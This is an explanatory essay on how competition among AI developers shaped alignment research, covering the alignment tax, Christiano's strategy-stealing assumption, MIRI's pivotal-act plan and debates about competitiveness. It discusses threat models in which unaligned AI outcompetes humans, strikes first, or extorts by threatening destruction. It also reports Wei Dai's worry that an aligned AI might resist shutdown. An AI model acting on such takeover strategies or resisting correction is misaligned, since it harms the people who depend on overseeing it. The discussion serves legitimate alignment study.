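# Competitiveness and the alignment tax: how competition among AI developers entered alignment research

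## The charge that alignment research ignored a world of many AI developers

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. The field began with the worry that a system could become very capable while pursuing something else, and that people would then find it hard to correct or stop. The companies and states that build advanced AI compete with one another. Safety work takes money, computing power and time, and it can make a product slower or less useful, so a developer who takes more care may fall behind one who takes less. Alignment researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra resources an aligned system requires and any performance it loses.

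People disagree about how much competition among AI developers has shaped alignment research. Critics say the field formed around the idea of a single superintelligent machine and has neglected a world with many AI developers and systems. Defenders of the field point mostly to prosaic alignment, which is research on aligning AI that companies build by scaling up existing machine-learning methods. Its researchers want safe systems to be able to compete with unsafe ones.

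### One machine, then one machine and one human

Much early writing about dangerous AI imagined a single system, far more intelligent than any person, that maximises some goal. The stock illustration is a factory AI with the goal of making paperclips, which ends up turning everything within reach into paperclips. Only one AI matters in this story. Nobody can stop it once it is running, so the whole problem is to get its goal right beforehand. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the picture its best-known form, although Bostrom also spent a chapter on futures in which several powers compete. (Writers on the subject call a future that one dominant AI or developer shapes "unipolar", and one that several shape "multipolar".)

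As machine learning improved, much of the technical work moved to the smaller problem of whether one AI system, given an instruction by one person, tries to do what that person wants. This is called the one-human-one-AI problem, or single-single alignment. Its great advantage is that researchers can run experiments on it. Critics complain that it leaves out everyone else, just as the paperclip story did.

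Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind write in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that most current safety methods were developed with "a single powerful A(G)I entity in mind". AGI is a system that can do any task people routinely do. Their examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer, and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning. They think general intelligence may instead appear first as a patchwork of narrower agents that pass work to one another. To produce a financial analysis, for example, one agent might search for market news and company filings, another extract revenue figures from the filings, and a third analyse the trends, while an orchestrating agent hands out the jobs and writes up the result. None of them could produce the report alone, and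 a test of any one of them would miss what the group can do. The paper supports its claim about "most" methods with examples rather than a count, but the methods it lists are the standard ones.

*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes a milder version of the complaint. It argues that focusing on the individual model was broadly adequate while people mostly used AI by putting one question to one model, but became inadequate when systems gained memory, tools and long-running contact with each other. On this account, the field was slow to adapt rather than wrong from the start. That seems to me the more believable explanation of the experimental work, though it does less to excuse the theorists, who were always writing about future systems.

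The critics have in mind risks that no single misbehaving party causes. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts usually sorted AI dangers into misuse, where a person does something malicious, and accidents, where a system does something unintended. Both categories direct attention to one agent whose better conduct would have prevented the harm. They proposed a third perspective, structural risk, for situations in which the danger would stay about the same even if any one agent behaved differently. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope got so steep than which event set it off.

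Nuclear deterrence shows why this matters for alignment. A state feels secure if its missiles and submarines could survive a first strike and hit back. If AI lets a rival track those submarines, the state may feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if its motives are purely defensive. Every AI system in this story could work exactly as its operator wishes. Solving the one-human-one-AI problem would leave the danger where it was, and might sharpen it, since the tracking would work better. (The essay *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* connects this family of ideas to the work of Andrew Critch, a prominent critic of the one-human-one-AI problem.)

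In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) made this neglected area a category of safety research, which they called systemic safety, alongside robustness, monitoring and alignment. Alignment deals with hazards inside the model, such as dishonesty or a tendency to seek power. Systemic safety deals with hazards in its surroundings, such as malicious uses of AI, poor judgement by political leaders and failures of cooperation. One of its topics is cooperative AI, the attempt to build systems that are good at escaping bad equilibria with people and with each other. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave this topic their highest rating for both importance and neglectedness.

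They do not themselves accuse alignment researchers of having pictured a lone maximiser, and their scores give reason to doubt that charge. Seven of their twelve problems got the top mark for neglect, including all four that they file under alignment. On their rough estimates, which they expected to change, alignment was as neglected in 2022 as the topics it had supposedly crowded out. Cooperative AI got the lowest mark for tractability, unlike most of the alignment problems. Researchers may have stayed away from it partly because they could not see how to make progress.

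Someone can believe that a lone misaligned superintelligence would be fatal and still think that alignment researchers spent too little time on the other ways things could go wrong. In a 2020 essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, Dafoe treated the superintelligence story as describing a sufficient condition for an existential catastrophe, but not a necessary one. He presented it alongside an "ecology" perspective, in which many different AI systems coexist.

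### Prosaic alignment and intent alignment

The research that best answers the charge owes a great deal to Paul Christiano, who ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI and later worked at the Alignment Research Center. In 2016 Christiano argued that people might build "prosaic" AGI, a system that can replicate human behaviour using known learning algorithms and much more computation, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano put the chance of this at more than 10%, which now looks very cautious, and argued for starting at once because, if the methods were already known, researchers could study how to align such a system before it was built. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, thought that aligning it was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that clearly demonstrating this would itself be valuable,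 because everyone would then know that safety depended on coordination.

Christiano had already described the danger as a world of autonomous organisations, each run by reinforcement learning (training by reward) to maximise its profit. They would make and sell things more cheaply than human firms, and they would also lobby, extort and manipulate. Existing law could govern them while they were weak, but as they grew stronger, neither their shareholders nor the police could control them. This looks more like a badly regulated industry than the paperclip story, and it dates from the early years of the research programme the critics describe.

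Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment involves only two parties, an AI system A and its operator H. A is aligned with H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In an interview with Filan (2021), Christiano called this property intent alignment. It concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges, and better information would fix its mistake.

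Christiano's definition mentions only an AI, A, and its operator, H. Wei Dai, who has long written about the strategic side of AI risk, objected that it treats urgent problems as mere matters of competence rather than alignment, including the problem of defending people's values against manipulation by other AI systems. Christiano replied that a narrow term lets people discuss distinct problems separately, and conceded that it had been wrong to justify the term by calling the excluded problems less urgent. His reply is a reasonable defense of the terminology, but it doesn't address the concern that the excluded problems will get less attention, since a field tends to work on the problems its definition covers.

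### Two meanings of "multipolar"

Prosaic alignment comes with a competitiveness requirement, which is that an aligned system should be about as capable and as cheap as the unaligned system a rival could build, and ready about as early. This requirement makes little sense unless other developers are competing, so the researchers who set it were already assuming a world of several developers. The charge that alignment research ignored such a world is therefore mistaken, at least about them.

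I think this reply is correct but incomplete. "Multipolar" can mean rivalry among the companies and states that build AI or interactions among deployed AI systems, and the reply covers only the first.

This kind of competition, between developers, is familiar from ordinary business. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give an example that involves only one AI system, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make their car look bad next to those of competitors.

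System interaction can cause problems even when each system is intent-aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its operator wants. For example, a household's AI assistant and a plumber's AI agent may deadlock over the price of a repair while the kitchen floods. The plumbers' agents in a town may also learn to keep prices high together, which would suit every plumber.

Either phenomenon can occur without the other. One company with no rivals could supply all the agents in the town, and two companies could race to build systems that never interact. Even someone who expects the race to end with a single winner has a reason to want alignment methods that put developers at little disadvantage, since such methods improve the odds that the winner uses them. The competitiveness requirement therefore shows that researchers expected developers to have rivals during the race, but it is weak evidence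 of what they expected afterwards and no evidence of whether they studied how aligned systems would treat one another.

Some evidence suggests that the two topics have received unequal attention. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics and identified 163 that either engage with the other field's positions or combine the concerns of both. About two dozen of the 163, or roughly 14 to 16%, discussed the idea that race incentives make safety a collective-action problem. Only six discussed the idea that the safety of individual systems does not establish the safety of many together.

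I would not rely heavily on these numbers. The 163 papers are under 5% of the collection, and the sample leaves out work that stays inside its own field, as most technical alignment research does. A language model assigned the themes, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check its assignments against an independent judgement. In the wider collection, they also list collusion among AI systems as a concern found mostly in safety papers, so at least some researchers in the field were working on it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has since included the stability of multi-agent systems, and it cites research arguing that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system even when nobody attacks them.

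### What would show that competition shaped the research

Even an assumption about developer competition may not affect the research, since a researcher can open a paper with a paragraph about racing companies and then do exactly what they would have done anyway. Better evidence that competition influenced the work would be a method that researchers dropped or redesigned because its alignment tax was too high, an experiment that measured the tax, or a topic that somebody chose because competing developers were likely to neglect it.

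Each of these cases can have another explanation. If a single developer with no rivals would have wanted the same feature, competition is not needed to explain it. A monopolist would also want a model that follows instructions, so the popularity of reinforcement learning from human feedback is poor evidence that anyone was thinking about rivals. The Uber brake is harder to judge. Besides the market, Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention pressure inside the company, where the engineers wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. That internal pressure could also arise at a firm with no competitors.

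Measured costs need to be interpreted with particular care, because researchers measure capability for opposite reasons. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to report how their methods affect general capability, such as a model's accuracy at classifying images. They say they worry that a safety method may make the system more capable, which they consider a risky side effect. Someone concerned about the alignment tax would worry about a drop in the same scores.

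Another part of Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper does take competition into account. Their questionnaire for safety researchers includes an item headed "Competitive Pressures", which asks whether the approach trades off strongly against general capabilities or economic utility. If it does, they count that as evidence that the approach is not viable unless firm regulations require it. A developer with no competitors might also dislike the trade-off, but it could accept the loss without needing a regulator to bind anyone else.

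The question is hardest to answer for research that tried to reduce the computing, delay or loss of speed that safety methods bring, because any developer would want less of these. A lone developer would welcome a method that halves the computing needed for safety training. But it could also accept a method that works but makes the system a third slower or delays it by a year, which a developer in a close race often could not. So the cases that count most are those in which researchers believed a method was safe but rejected or rebuilt it because of a burden that a developer without rivals could have accepted.

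## From competition among developers to the demand for competitive methods

The competitiveness requirement rests on an argument Christiano made in 2016, when he introduced the idea of prosaic AI. He described automated firms that outcompete human ones and escape the law's control, then asked what people could do if they saw this coming and had no alignment method ready to use.

Developers could hold the technology back by refusing to let powerful reinforcement-learning systems act on their own, or by handicapping them until humans could keep effective control. If everyone agreed to do this, each party would have a reason to cheat, because a company that skimped on the restrictions would gain an economic advantage over those that didn't. Some people might also cheat because they would prefer a world that machines dominate. The more powerful the unrestricted systems were, the more a cheater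 could gain, and Christiano thought that even a few defectors might rapidly overtake the honest majority.

Defectors with better AI can reinvest what they earn, so their share of the world's resources grows. Ordinary free-riding doesn't compound in this way. If one factory in a hundred dumps waste into a river, the river gets roughly a hundredth of the waste it would get if they all did. As an invented example, suppose the defectors start with 1% of all resources and double them every year, while the careful 99% double theirs every two years. The defectors catch up after a little over thirteen years. The time to parity is the logarithm of the starting ratio (here 99) divided by the difference between the two growth rates, so an alignment method that halved the difference would give the careful majority about thirteen more years. A safety measure that costs a fixed sum once hardly matters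 in this calculation, but one that slows growth every year, however slightly, eventually lets the defectors overtake.

Each step of Christiano's argument requires more than one actor, since some make an agreement, others break it, and the defectors overtake the majority. Christiano compared the situation to the spread of nuclear weapons. He expected it to be worse if politics were tense or dysfunctional, or if many separate groups were developing AI. He thought the world would probably cope, but he was very unhappy with "a significant risk of trouble" when so few other things could permanently ruin humanity's future.

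Alignment research can reduce what a developer gains by cheating on the agreement. If a method made unrestricted AI safe without reducing its performance, a company would gain nothing by leaving it out, and only those who wanted machines to take over would have a reason to. If the method makes the system much worse, it is another handicap, and safety again depends on developers keeping the agreement. A method's value therefore depends both on whether it works and on how little a developer would gain by doing without it.

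Christiano put the point more strongly in a 2018 podcast interview, saying that pressure from rivals "in some sense, is the only reason there's a problem". In a world with perfectly secure property, he argued, anyone worried about AI could keep their land and resources, ignore everyone else and work as slowly as they liked. In the real world, going faster gets you a larger share of whatever nobody owns yet. He expected a country ten years ahead of another in technology to reach space first and claim more of what is there, even without a war.

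He then took some of this back. Most people want nicer things next year, he said, so many would deploy AI as soon as it was practical even if nobody forced them to hurry. He guessed offhand that the problem would be "a third as large" without competition, which gives a rough idea of how he divided the blame between rivalry and impatience.

Christiano saw two ways to relieve the pressure. Everyone could agree to build AI that does what people want, or researchers could make enough technical progress that such AI was no worse than the alternative. He thought people's behavior accounted for more of the uncertainty about the outcome than technical research done in advance. But he also thought 10% more research would be very cheap, while an equally large change in people's behavior would be an "epic project". This helps explain why he worked on training methods rather than treaties, even though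 he saw AI risk mainly as a problem among competitors.

### MIRI's smaller target

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also expected AI developers to have rivals, but it drew a different conclusion. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) described the route to a good future that it considered most likely. A well-run project would build a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities needed to end the period of acute danger, and use it to develop technology that stops anyone else from causing a catastrophe. Humanity could then take its time over the larger questions. MIRI wanted the system to be limited because it expected each extra ability to make alignment harder. Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, added that developers should also over-engineer safety rather than skimp on it.

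MIRI had in mind a task-directed AGI. *Task AGI*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each limited enough to complete with a bounded amount of effort. The system can also ask its user what an ambiguous order means. MIRI's stock example is an AI that somebody can tell to work out how to copy a strawberry without messing anything else up too badly. Such an AI doesn't have to run a company or win a market. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for even less. He didn't require an AI with exactly human values, and would settle for a powerful one that carried out a "pivotal superhuman engineering task" without being very likely to kill everyone.

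This plan still had to account for competition, since MIRI said that the project would need a large enough lead over its rivals to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. Yudkowsky has argued that, somewhere between three months and two years after the first AGI, too many actors would have code that could destroy the world if they turned up its intelligence. The first developer would have to prevent this within that interval, through what MIRI's writers call a pivotal act. MIRI and Christiano both assumed a race, but MIRI wanted the leader to end it, while Christiano expected it to continue with aligned AI remaining competitive.

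In *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), an interview by the research group AI Impacts, Christiano called competitiveness "a key desideratum" and said the strawberry example makes it easy to overlook, because it is a little odd to ask whether an AI copies a strawberry as well as anyone else's AI could. He suspected that there were many ways to build a very smart system that could copy a strawberry safely, but that it would be harder to build one that could also keep up with unaligned systems.

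Christiano attributed MIRI's willingness to settle for less partly to its pessimism. He thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve alignment so thoroughly in theory that building an aligned system would take no additional engineering effort. By his account, MIRI put the chance close to zero. Anyone who thinks that will look for the weakest system that could do the job. Much of the disagreement about competitiveness therefore came from disagreement about how hard alignment is.

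They also disagreed about how the first very powerful AI would arrive. Christiano doubted that its developer would have much of a lead, because the world would already contain a lot of AI that was almost as good. In 2018 he said that by the time an AI could take over every computer on the internet, much dumber AIs would already have taken over the easy ones. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he wrote that the idea of a pivotal act "seems misguided". He argued that aligned systems could reduce the danger through many ordinary contributions, such as speeding up alignment research, giving convincing demonstrations of the risk, and using up the "free energy", the easy gains that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. He also wrote that a laboratory with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could dictate a new world order, and that states would rightly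 see it as a threat to their existence.

The free-energy argument holds only if aligned systems are nearly as good as unaligned ones, since much weaker systems would leave the best opportunities for others to take. Christiano told researchers to keep "competitive AI alignment" in mind as their day-to-day goal, rather than a story about how their AI would perform some particular act.

Bensinger replied that if destroying is easier than defending, a world with equally capable aligned and misaligned systems could still end in disaster, so somebody would need to perform a pivotal act anyway. Christiano answered that this would be a general problem with destructive technology, much like terrorism, and that states could respond with better defences, laws and treaties. Although the problem might arise only a few years after AGI, he argued, fast AI systems working on humans' behalf would by then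 have done the equivalent of decades of thinking about it. His answer assumes that defenders would have those years. If an attacker could strike decisively within weeks, an equally capable AI would be of little help to them.

### When an aligned system can afford to be worse

Wei Dai compared five stories of how work on AI safety might lead to a good future, and asked whether each could still succeed if safety measures made the AI less capable. He answered with an unqualified no for only one, in which aligned AIs keep competing with other AIs for resources and influence. That was also the only story that needed neither a capability advantage over rivals nor strong global coordination. A lead or an enforceable agreement can make up for a weaker system, but competitiveness becomes essential when a developer has neither.

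In the simplest case, a developer has a long lead. If it is two years ahead, it can use a method that delays its system by one year and still deploy first. The requirement is also looser when the developer needs the system for only one decisive use, because a system built to do one job need not be good at others. But the developer still has to finish that job before its rivals catch up, so MIRI's plan allowed an aligned system to be narrow but not very late.

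Enforced coordination goes furthest, since it can remove the faster competitor altogether. MIRI's Technical Governance Team now recommends it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and prohibit research leading towards superintelligence. The parties would not trust one another, so much of the proposal concerns verifying compliance. The team admits that the political will does not yet exist. Christiano wrote in 2022 that a policy of not building powerful AI would be very difficult, because it would require a kind of international cooperation that has often failed even when the temptation to cheat was much weaker.

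A developer with no rivals might be in a hurry too, but it could still accept a year's delay, because nobody would take its place in the meantime. If a developer with rivals waits, its caution may achieve little, because the world may end up running on a less careful company's systems. How much delay such a developer will accept also depends on how far ahead it is. Impatience explains why developers want safety to be a small burden, but only competition explains why they should measure that burden against a system that somebody else could build.

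Competition can also come from a developer's own AI. If the only developer in the world lost control of one of its systems, its remaining aligned systems would have to compete with that system well enough to protect people from it.

People in the industry now use this need for protection as a reason to move quickly. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who considers it the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. Pachocki says powerful aligned AI will have to secure infrastructure and defend people against rogue agents in real time, but he also warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness. Christiano used a similar premise to argue that researchers should look for safety methods that barely reduce a system's competitiveness. The premise supports moving quickly only if the models a company trains quickly turn out to be aligned,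 because otherwise the company is adding to the threat.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Even if researchers make aligned AI as capable as any other, some unaligned AI will probably exist too, and it isn't obvious that humans will keep control of the future. They could if the strategy-stealing assumption, which Christiano named in 2019, is true. The assumption is that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence.

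The name comes from game theory. In some symmetric games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player provably has no winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and both would be certain to win, which is impossible. It is enough that both players have equally good options, and neither has to watch the other and copy its moves.

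In Christiano's example, unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans are divided into 99 groups with 1% each, and every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, there are 100 equal competitors. Each can expect to end up with 1% of the influence, so humans as a whole can expect to keep 99%. Christiano took this argument from Jessica Taylor, whose theorems cover fairly narrow cases, so it applies to the real world only by analogy. One theorem concerns a very specific type of game, and the other assumes a coalition of a certain size that already knows the other players' strategies.

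Christiano used "flexible influence" to mean influence that people can acquire now and decide how to use later. Humans need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants paperclips does. Copying that AI's paperclip factories would be useless, but much of its plan would consist of getting things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as money and computers. An aligned AI can make the same investments and keep the proceeds for humans.

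The assumption gives alignment research a more modest goal. An AI that was supposed to build the best possible future would need to know what that was, and a mistake might be permanent. An AI that helps people keep their share only has to gather and protect resources as well as an unaligned system would, while leaving people in charge. Humans can then take as long as they need to work out what a good future is. Christiano said this goal was an important reason he thought alignment was solvable. He told AI Impacts that he wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans had been in. He described MIRI's goal as guaranteeing that nobody ever created unaligned AI.

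Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and considered alignment the most important. If every smart AI inevitably wanted paperclips, building a very smart AI would be a good strategy for someone who wanted paperclips and a terrible one for everyone else. The assumption can also fail less drastically. If aligned systems are slower or less capable than unaligned ones, each human group gains less with its 1% than the AI does with its own, and the division into 100 equal competitors no longer holds. This is why the competitiveness requirement matters so much to Christiano's wider argument.

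Several of the other failures, including persuasion, would remain even without an alignment tax. If an AI is trying to do whatever Paul wants, an opponent can interfere by changing what Paul wants. Paul could avoid this by talking to people only under careful control, but most people would hate to live that way. Some ideas may also be more persuasive than others. If it were easier to convince people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to convince them of something subtler, the side with the simple ideology would have a strategy that nobody else could copy. Christiano credited Wei Dai with emphasising this problem.

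Bargaining can also break the symmetry. Suppose that 99% of agents have one set of values, 1% have another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't make the same threat, because it cares too much about the world. Christiano had no strong view about how serious this problem was. A related worry is that AIs whose goals are easy to write down might merge those goals into an explicit compromise and act as one. Humans who haven't decided what they want can't easily do this, so they may fail to form 99 coalitions that are each as efficient as the AIs' coalition. Christiano expected existing ways of governing shared resources to keep this problem manageable.

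People also want things besides influence. If humans devote only a tenth of their resources to the long-run future and the AI devotes all of its own, the AI's 1% competes with about 10% rather than 99%, and the AI could end up with nearly a tenth of the influence. Christiano regarded this mostly as a one-time advantage and thought a majority might recover the lost influence, for instance by taxing savers.

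Christiano concluded that the assumption was not really true but was a good enough approximation to reason with. Several readers thought his own list undermined this conclusion, and one wrote that the essay had made a persuasive case that the assumption was mostly false. Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on alignment research, accepted that humans would probably keep 99% of resources if they started with that share, had solved alignment and weren't fighting each other. But he wondered how the world would get into that position. He was more worried that people would fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AIs anyway, in which case he expected those AIs to get most of the resources.

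Another reader compared the idea to a gunfighter who plans to copy a faster opponent's strategy of shooting first. The comparison isn't quite fair if it means that humans must wait to see what the AI does, since the assumption requires only that they have an equally good strategy available from the start. But it does identify a serious difficulty, because an AI that cares nothing for people could use a secret first strike, perhaps with a plague, that its opponents could neither copy nor survive. Christiano's list includes this kind of human fragility. He also pointed out that a majority can often just stop a minority instead of matching its strategies, although it would first have to know that the minority was dangerous.

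The argument thus shifts from rivalry among developers towards interactions among many AI systems, which it simplifies by treating each AI or human group mainly as a competitor for shares of the future. Andrew Critch later challenged Christiano on the separate question of how aligned systems should bargain or cooperate.

### Wei Dai's objection

Christiano wanted an AI that defers to people. It would act on its user's short-term preferences, keep the user informed and accept correction, without pursuing long-term goals of its own. Wei Dai doubted that such an AI could compete with an unaligned AI, which would make long-range plans of superhuman quality. If the aligned AI relied on its user to work out which resources would matter in twenty years, it would inherit the user's mistakes, and its opponents would exploit them.

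Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. You can see that your opponent is getting better positions, and you may understand that you should be doing the same, but that doesn't help you do it. Your only real chance is to let an AI of your own that plays to win choose every move, and then it no longer defers to you in any important sense. Dai suspected that Christiano was using "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that the AI would be safe and much more broadly when arguing that it would be competitive.

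Christiano replied that he meant preferences closer to "make me money, and make sure that I stay in control of it", or even "get me flexible influence that I can use later", rather than "start a car company". He meant what the user would want after thinking it through, not what the user would say if asked today. If the user has good reason to believe that other agents are gathering more useful resources, an AI trying to do what the user wants will start gathering them too. It would also know as much about the value of those resources as an unaligned AI, because its training would draw on the judgement of an even smarter AI.

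Dai also objected that an AI might resist its user's attempt to shut it down if it decided that the user, on reflection, would not want it to shut down. MIRI's researchers had used the word "corrigible" for an AI that cooperates with attempts to correct it or turn it off, and Christiano's version of corrigibility did not guarantee this. Christiano accepted that people might want to enforce such cooperation in every case for robustness. He also agreed that his argument still required the AI to be trying to do the right thing, and he thought the approach was most likely to fail on this requirement.

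His reply answers the charge that a deferential AI must be a poor planner, but it does so by moving much of the judgement from the person to the machine. The user no longer has to understand each plan, but must trust the AI's idea of what they would want if they understood it. A developer with a long lead could avoid some of this risk by choosing an AI that did only what people could follow, and accepting slower progress. Competition rules out that choice, so here it affects how an aligned AI has to behave as well as how large the alignment tax can be.

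### Whether good values can compete

In a July 2025 talk in San Francisco called "Can goodness compete?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked what would happen if all these technical problems went away. He assumed that AI would eventually beat humans at nearly every kind of work. This need not be a disaster for human values, he said, because a worker can serve someone else's values. A parent who hires a security guard can keep the children safe without being good at fighting. People might likewise own AIs that make money and fight wars on their behalf.

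An alignment tax could come from two sources. It may be difficult to give an AI good values, and technical alignment research tries to reduce this tax. But good values might themselves be a disadvantage. A company whose AI refuses to lie to customers could lose business to one whose AI lies well, even if the honest AI was cheap to train. Better training methods would not help, because the honest AI would already be doing exactly what its owners wanted.

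Carlsmith separates failures of this kind from contests that leave everybody worse off, such as arms races. The parties to an arms race would all prefer to have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else, so they share an interest in a credible agreement. An agreement won't help against an opponent that likes the contest, such as Carlsmith's "locust", an agent that values growing and burning resources for their own sake. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser both want to arrive in a new galaxy with something left to use, but a locust would burn the whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. It has no reason to compromise, and nobody who wants to use the galaxy can copy its strategy.

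It is unclear whether locusts would win. One commenter on the talk estimated an 80% or so chance that defenders have the advantage in space. By that estimate, letting locusts loose might reduce the future's value by only about 20%. Carlsmith said people often tell him they are confident that defenders have the advantage, but he did not share their confidence. He also suggested that a world of locusts might contain consciousness and considerable variety, since even locusts would have to build spaceships and solve new problems.

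Still, he was inclined to think that the best futures would require people to constrain competition, perhaps by forbidding anyone to create such agents. The power to enforce this also frightened him, because it could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Locusts are speculation about the distant future, and nobody knows whether AIs with such values would ever have much power. The point about honesty in business is much easier to accept, and because of it companies already have a reason to prefer AIs with fewer scruples.

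Even an AI's generosity to its owners could put it at a disadvantage. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) contains a formal model in which AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave a share of their resources to humans, while misaligned ones keep that share for their own goals and so grow faster. If any AI with resources is insufficiently aligned, the human share eventually falls to a baseline level or lower, even if another AI is well aligned.

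Christiano's assumption suggests one remedy. Humans could let their AIs reinvest everything until the competition was over and collect their share afterwards, which would let aligned variants grow just as fast. But people would need some of that share to live on in the meantime, and most would want more than the minimum. The other remedy is to punish misaligned AIs. In the model, a population of aligned AIs can keep out misaligned variants only if the penalty those variants should expect is at least as large as the share that aligned AIs leave to humans, so enforcement has to be more effective when humans receive more. If aligned AIs gave people a fifth of what they had, a misaligned AI would need to expect to lose at least a fifth to sanctions.

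## What the alignment tax measures

How well people could compete with unaligned AI depends on how much they sacrifice by aligning their own AI. Researchers measure that sacrifice as the alignment tax. A reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, defines the tax as the additional cost a developer bears to make its AI system aligned, compared with what it would spend on one that isn't. That cost can be money, developers' time, extra computing power ("compute") or worse performance.

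The entry describes two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so a developer might as well do it. With the maximum tax, aligning a system removes all of its performance. Alignment is then useless, and the only choices are an unaligned AI or no benefit from AI. According to the entry, the actual tax probably falls somewhere in between.

The tax compares an aligned system with the unaligned version the same developer could have built, whereas the competitiveness requirement compares it with what a rival could build. Suppose a developer's methods are twice as efficient as its rival's. A 50% tax would still leave it with the cheaper system. Another developer with no tax could still be uncompetitive because its chips are worse. A low tax keeps a careful developer competitive only if the developers are otherwise roughly level, as Christiano expected them to be.

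### From added development time to a "tax"

Christiano used the term "alignment tax" in a talk at a 2019 conference in San Francisco, published as text in *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). Wiktionary lists the talk as the earliest recorded use. Christiano described a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent, and he called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He credited the idea to Yudkowsky. The essay *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* also credits Yudkowsky and says that Christiano popularised the term.

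Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that an aligned AI takes longer to build because it needs extra code and testing, and because its builders can't always do things the fastest way. The page, which he wrote for the reference site Arbital, compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. He claimed that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

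Some of the added time would go into building tools to monitor the AI, and some into waiting for people to approve its major steps, which they could not do at machine speed. The programmers would also stop work whenever something surprised them, whereas a team cutting corners would try another patch. Yudkowsky's evidence was mostly analogy. NASA, for instance, produced almost bug-free software for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. He thought alignment could be easy in theory and still take 50% longer in practice, as demanding software projects often do. The analogies make some delay very plausible, but they are little help in estimating its size.

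People who worried about a lone superintelligence were thinking about rival developers too. Few writers are as closely tied to that picture as Yudkowsky, and his page describes the danger from one such system. But the extra time alignment takes is only dangerous if somebody else can use it. The page doesn't discuss a race, so it would be weak evidence alone, but MIRI said in the same year that a safe project would need a lead over its rivals. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* later connected the extra time to the need for a lead. It warns that because alignment adds significant development time, careless groups will by default overtake careful ones and destroy the world. It therefore calls for a careful group with enough resources to hope for a lead of more than a year, and enough secrecy to keep it.

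### Performance, cost and date

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes three things that Christiano's "competitive" could mean. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its competitors. It is cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or run, and date-competitive if developers can create it as soon as the others, or not much later.

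Which kind matters most depends on the scenario. Kokotajlo imagined a system that, once it reaches some level of ability, improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. In that case, a rival system that takes a hundred days longer to build loses, even if it is twice as capable and half the price. If AI systems instead take over the economy over several decades, a hundred days hardly matter, and the designs with the best combination of performance and cost win. In a third scenario, a few powerful factions scheme against each other for most of a decade, and having the most capable AI advisers matters much more than having cheap ones.

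Several readers thought three kinds of competitiveness were too many, though they disagreed about which two to merge. Christiano would have merged cost and performance, because a developer can usually trade one for the other, and he preferred to describe a system as "competitive with X% overhead". Even for nuclear weapons, he said, you could ask how much more it would cost to do the same damage with conventional bombs. Kokotajlo replied that the exchange rate varies a lot. Being twice as intelligent might be worth as much as being a quarter of the price in the gradual scenario, and as much as being 1% of the price among the scheming factions.

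Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, merged cost and date into the question of how hard a system is to train, and asked separately how useful the trained system would be. He later used a similar pair of questions to judge research proposals. A third reader wanted to merge performance and date, because the performance of most alignment methods will depend on how much research goes into them. Kokotajlo suggested saying just "competitiveness" unless the difference mattered, and Hubinger pointed out that every way of merging two of the three now had a supporter.

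Christiano's single percentage is the easiest to work with, and it suits a market in which customers can make up for a weaker system by buying more of it. It works badly when quantity can't replace quality, as when a government needs one excellent strategist and may get little from ten mediocre ones. Kokotajlo's date category also covers a case that a percentage leaves out, in which a method would be effective and carry a low tax but researchers haven't finished inventing it.

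### Turning extra cost into delay

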